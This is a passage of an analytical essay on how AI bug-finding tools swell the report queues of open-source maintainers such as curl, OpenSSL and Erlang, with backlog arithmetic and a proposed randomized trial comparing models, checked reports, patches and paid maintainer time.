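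Giving a maintainer the best model does not necessarily stop new bug reports from arriving. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's scanner showed an empty list. The next day he had 29 reports from Aisle's system, and Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, counts six CVEs among them. Fort's company sells that system, but Stenberg's own posts confirm the sequence. The 45 reports from OSS Scanner followed in November. Even if a head start lets maintainers clean up their code before anyone else looks, later tools will probably find more.

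### A queue of 70 reports a month

If all 70 of OpenSSL's monthly messages were flaw reports and each took four hours to assess, the work would take 280 hours a month. Some are only enquiries, but four hours is a modest estimate, since Stenberg puts the time at "hours to days per issue". A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the project would need one and three-quarter people before anyone wrote a fix. When it received nine messages a month, the same work would have taken 36 hours, less than one working week.

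If the project has one full-time person for this work, 40 reports are cleared each month and 30 are left over. The table below shows the backlog over six months under different kinds of help. The 40% saving is what AI users reported for code review in the Linux Foundation survey, and the 30% is the share of duplicates among the reports sent to Akrites.

| Change | Reports a month | Hours needed a month | Hours available | Backlog after six months |
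|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 280 | 160 | 180 |
| Outsiders get better models and send half as many again | 105 | 420 | 160 | 390 |
| Somebody else removes duplicates | 49 | 196 | 160 | 54 |
| The maintainer uses AI and saves 40% of the time | 70 | 168 | 160 | 20 |
| Both of the last two | 49 | 118 | 160 | 0 |
| A second full-time person | 70 | 280 | 320 | 0 |

In the last two cases the team has about 40 hours a month left to write and release fixes. All the figures except the 70, the 30% and the 40% are invented, and a real project would respond by skimming or rejecting reports sooner.

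AI access can therefore lengthen the queue if outsiders use a strong model to search for flaws and report them, or shorten it if maintainers use one to save hours of reading reports. The sceptics' claim is right about outsiders' access, but it doesn't follow that access is useless to maintainers.

The cost of searching code for flaws has also fallen much faster than the cost of reading the results. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells application-security tools. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Paying an engineer to spend half an hour reading each one would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

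### Maintainers who use AI to triage and patch

In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers used AI to help vet contributions, mostly to summarise a change or look for logical mistakes. People who used AI also estimated that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code. The savings were smaller on harder work, and about one in five developers said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Security repairs are often that complex.

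AI access made two people working on Erlang's security far more productive, but it also left them exhausted. In April a developer called Peter Ullrich tried AI on the language's code and found a flaw serious enough for a CVE. He and Jonatan Männchen, who is in charge of security at the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, then searched the core packages and kept finding more flaws. Janowski blames the resulting delays on the tools for processing reports, which the foundation has rebuilt to speed up triage, but he also says the two men were working at a pace they could not sustain.

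AI systems can now also write patches in bulk. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one $1.2 million run produced 948 working ways to take full control of a Linux machine, along with a patch for each flaw. An AI company could agree to search code only in runs that also produce patches. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

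Someone still has to judge each patch that an AI tool produces. Stenberg's team found some of the scanner's patches to curl almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. According to the paper by six experts that Zorz describes, AI contributions may improve, but people must still assess the extra volume. The experts also doubt that restricting the strongest security models to trusted users will help, because general-purpose models keep getting better.

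Stenberg expects the flood of AI-found bugs to slow eventually, because these bugs were already in the code. New findings in curl tend to be less serious than earlier ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the shortage of people to make repairs will ease in time, but the benefit of searching with a still stronger model will decline too.

### What kind of help the evidence favours

Having their own access to an AI model helps maintainers who have paid time to use it, as it did at Mozilla and at the companies using Claude Security. For a volunteer with two hours a week, the model would find bugs that nobody has time to fix.

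Checking reports saves maintainers the most time when the checker applies the project's own rules. The firms that check findings for Anthropic confirm that a bug exists, and they agree with Claude's severity rating for 88% of the findings they have reviewed and reported. Maintainers agree with Claude much less often, probably because they know how people use the program. A checker using curl's rules could have sent the five vulnerabilities first and filed the 36 ordinary bugs as ordinary bugs.

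Patches help less than one might expect, because writing the fix is often the quick part. Maintainers had yet to merge nearly a third of the patches sent under Patch the Planet. A patch is probably most useful when it comes with a test that fails while the flaw is present and passes once it is fixed, because the maintainer can then check the patch in minutes.

Paid time is the only one of these that adds hours to every step, including the decision to accept a fix, the release and the backports. Nobody seems to have measured how many more flaws a project repairs when its maintainers get a salary, so the case for paid time rests mostly on arithmetic. Outside help can at least add checking capacity, since the security firms that Anthropic engaged reviewed about 4,500 more findings between May and November. But new people need time to learn a codebase and earn trust, so the quickest gain should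 come from paying existing maintainers to work more hours. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund will support patching live vulnerabilities, but it provides credits, which cannot pay for those hours.

On present evidence, understaffed projects should first get paid maintainer time and a few checked reports, and well-staffed projects should get the model. I am more confident about the well-staffed projects, because Mozilla and several Glasswing partners have shown that this works in practice.

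### Comparing projects that get different help

Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects and knows when it sent each report, when somebody replied and when a patch appeared. It could publish the share of serious flaws patched within 90 days, without naming the projects, grouped by how many active maintainers each project has and how many reports it received. If one-person projects did as well as large ones, a shortage of people would be a poor explanation for the low patch totals. If the share fell steeply as reports per maintainer rose, sending more reports would do little good. The analysis would need to use maintainers' own severity ratings where they exist.

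Such figures could not show what would have happened with different help, because busy projects differ from quiet ones in many other ways. For that, a funder could take 400 volunteer-run projects, each with at least five confirmed serious flaws still open, and divide them at random into five groups of 80. Each project in the first four groups would receive help worth $20,000:

- a strong model, with credits to run it
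- reports that an engineer has checked against the project's threat model
- the same reports with a tested patch for each flaw
- pay for the existing maintainers' time

The fifth group would get only the ordinary reports. The total cost would be $6.4 million, less than a fifth of the face value of Anthropic's August fund, but the pay would have to be in cash.

After six months the funder would count the serious flaws fixed in released versions, the hours maintainers had spent, the repairs that caused new faults, and the maintainers who had quit. If the projects with a model fixed as many flaws as those with paid maintainers, the sceptics would be wrong and AI companies could simply widen access. If the projects with a model collected more findings but released no more fixes than the fifth group, the sceptics would be right about volunteer projects. A second run with professionally staffed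 projects would probably produce a different result, and funders would need both results before applying one rule to everyone.
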